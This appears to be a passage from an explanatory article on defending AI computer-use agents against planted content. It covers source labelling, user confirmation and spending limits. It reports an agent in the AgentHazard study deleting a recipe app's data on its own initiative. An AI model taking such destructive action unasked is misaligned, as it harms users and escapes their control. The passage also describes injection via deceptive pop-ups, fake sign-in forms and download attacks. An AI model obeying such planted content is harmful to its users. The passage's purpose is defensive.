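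To guard against planted content, an agent needs to know who wrote it. Liu and colleagues propose that operating systems let developers mark each element with its source. The rail app could then label a notice about cancelled trains as its own and a comment as a passenger's. The agent would still have to use the label sensibly, but it would no longer have to guess the source from how the text looks. The proposal depends on developers adding this information, and many don't even add the names that screen readers need.

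### Limits and confirmation

An agent will still believe some false information after these checks, so it also matters what a mistaken agent can do. The AgentHazard agent that cleared a recipe app's data came up with the deletion itself and was able to carry it out. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents should get the user's explicit consent before any action that could destroy data, even when the app seems to be broken.

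Such a rule has to depend on an action's consequence, such as spending money, deleting data, granting a permission or sending a password, rather than on the type of action. Chen and colleagues point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a simple click can be high-risk if it confirms something destructive. Pressing Buy and opening a menu are both clicks.

Some of those consequences are easier to detect than deception. A browser can detect that a click has started a download without determining whether the pop-up was deceptive. Asking the user to approve the download at that point could have interrupted the download attacks in the November benchmark, including the adapted ones. The fake sign-in forms are harder to stop this way, because the user may expect to sign in and approve the request.

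Confirmation also works only if the user sees accurate information. Suppose the agent has read the old fare and asks, "Buy this ticket for £12.40?" The user agrees, and the app charges £17.90. The question should show the current price from the payment page and the address of the site that will receive the money. Even then, people may approve without reading. Nearly all the participants in *The Obvious Invisible Threat* accepted the malicious privacy policy.

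Operator left many tasks unfinished in that study, which suggests that frequent questions also cause problems. A fixed spending limit avoids some of these interruptions. If the user gives the agent a payment card that refuses any charge over £15, the agent can buy the £12.40 ticket without asking. The card will refuse the £17.90 charge whatever the agent believes about the fare, but it won't stop the agent from buying the wrong ticket for £14.
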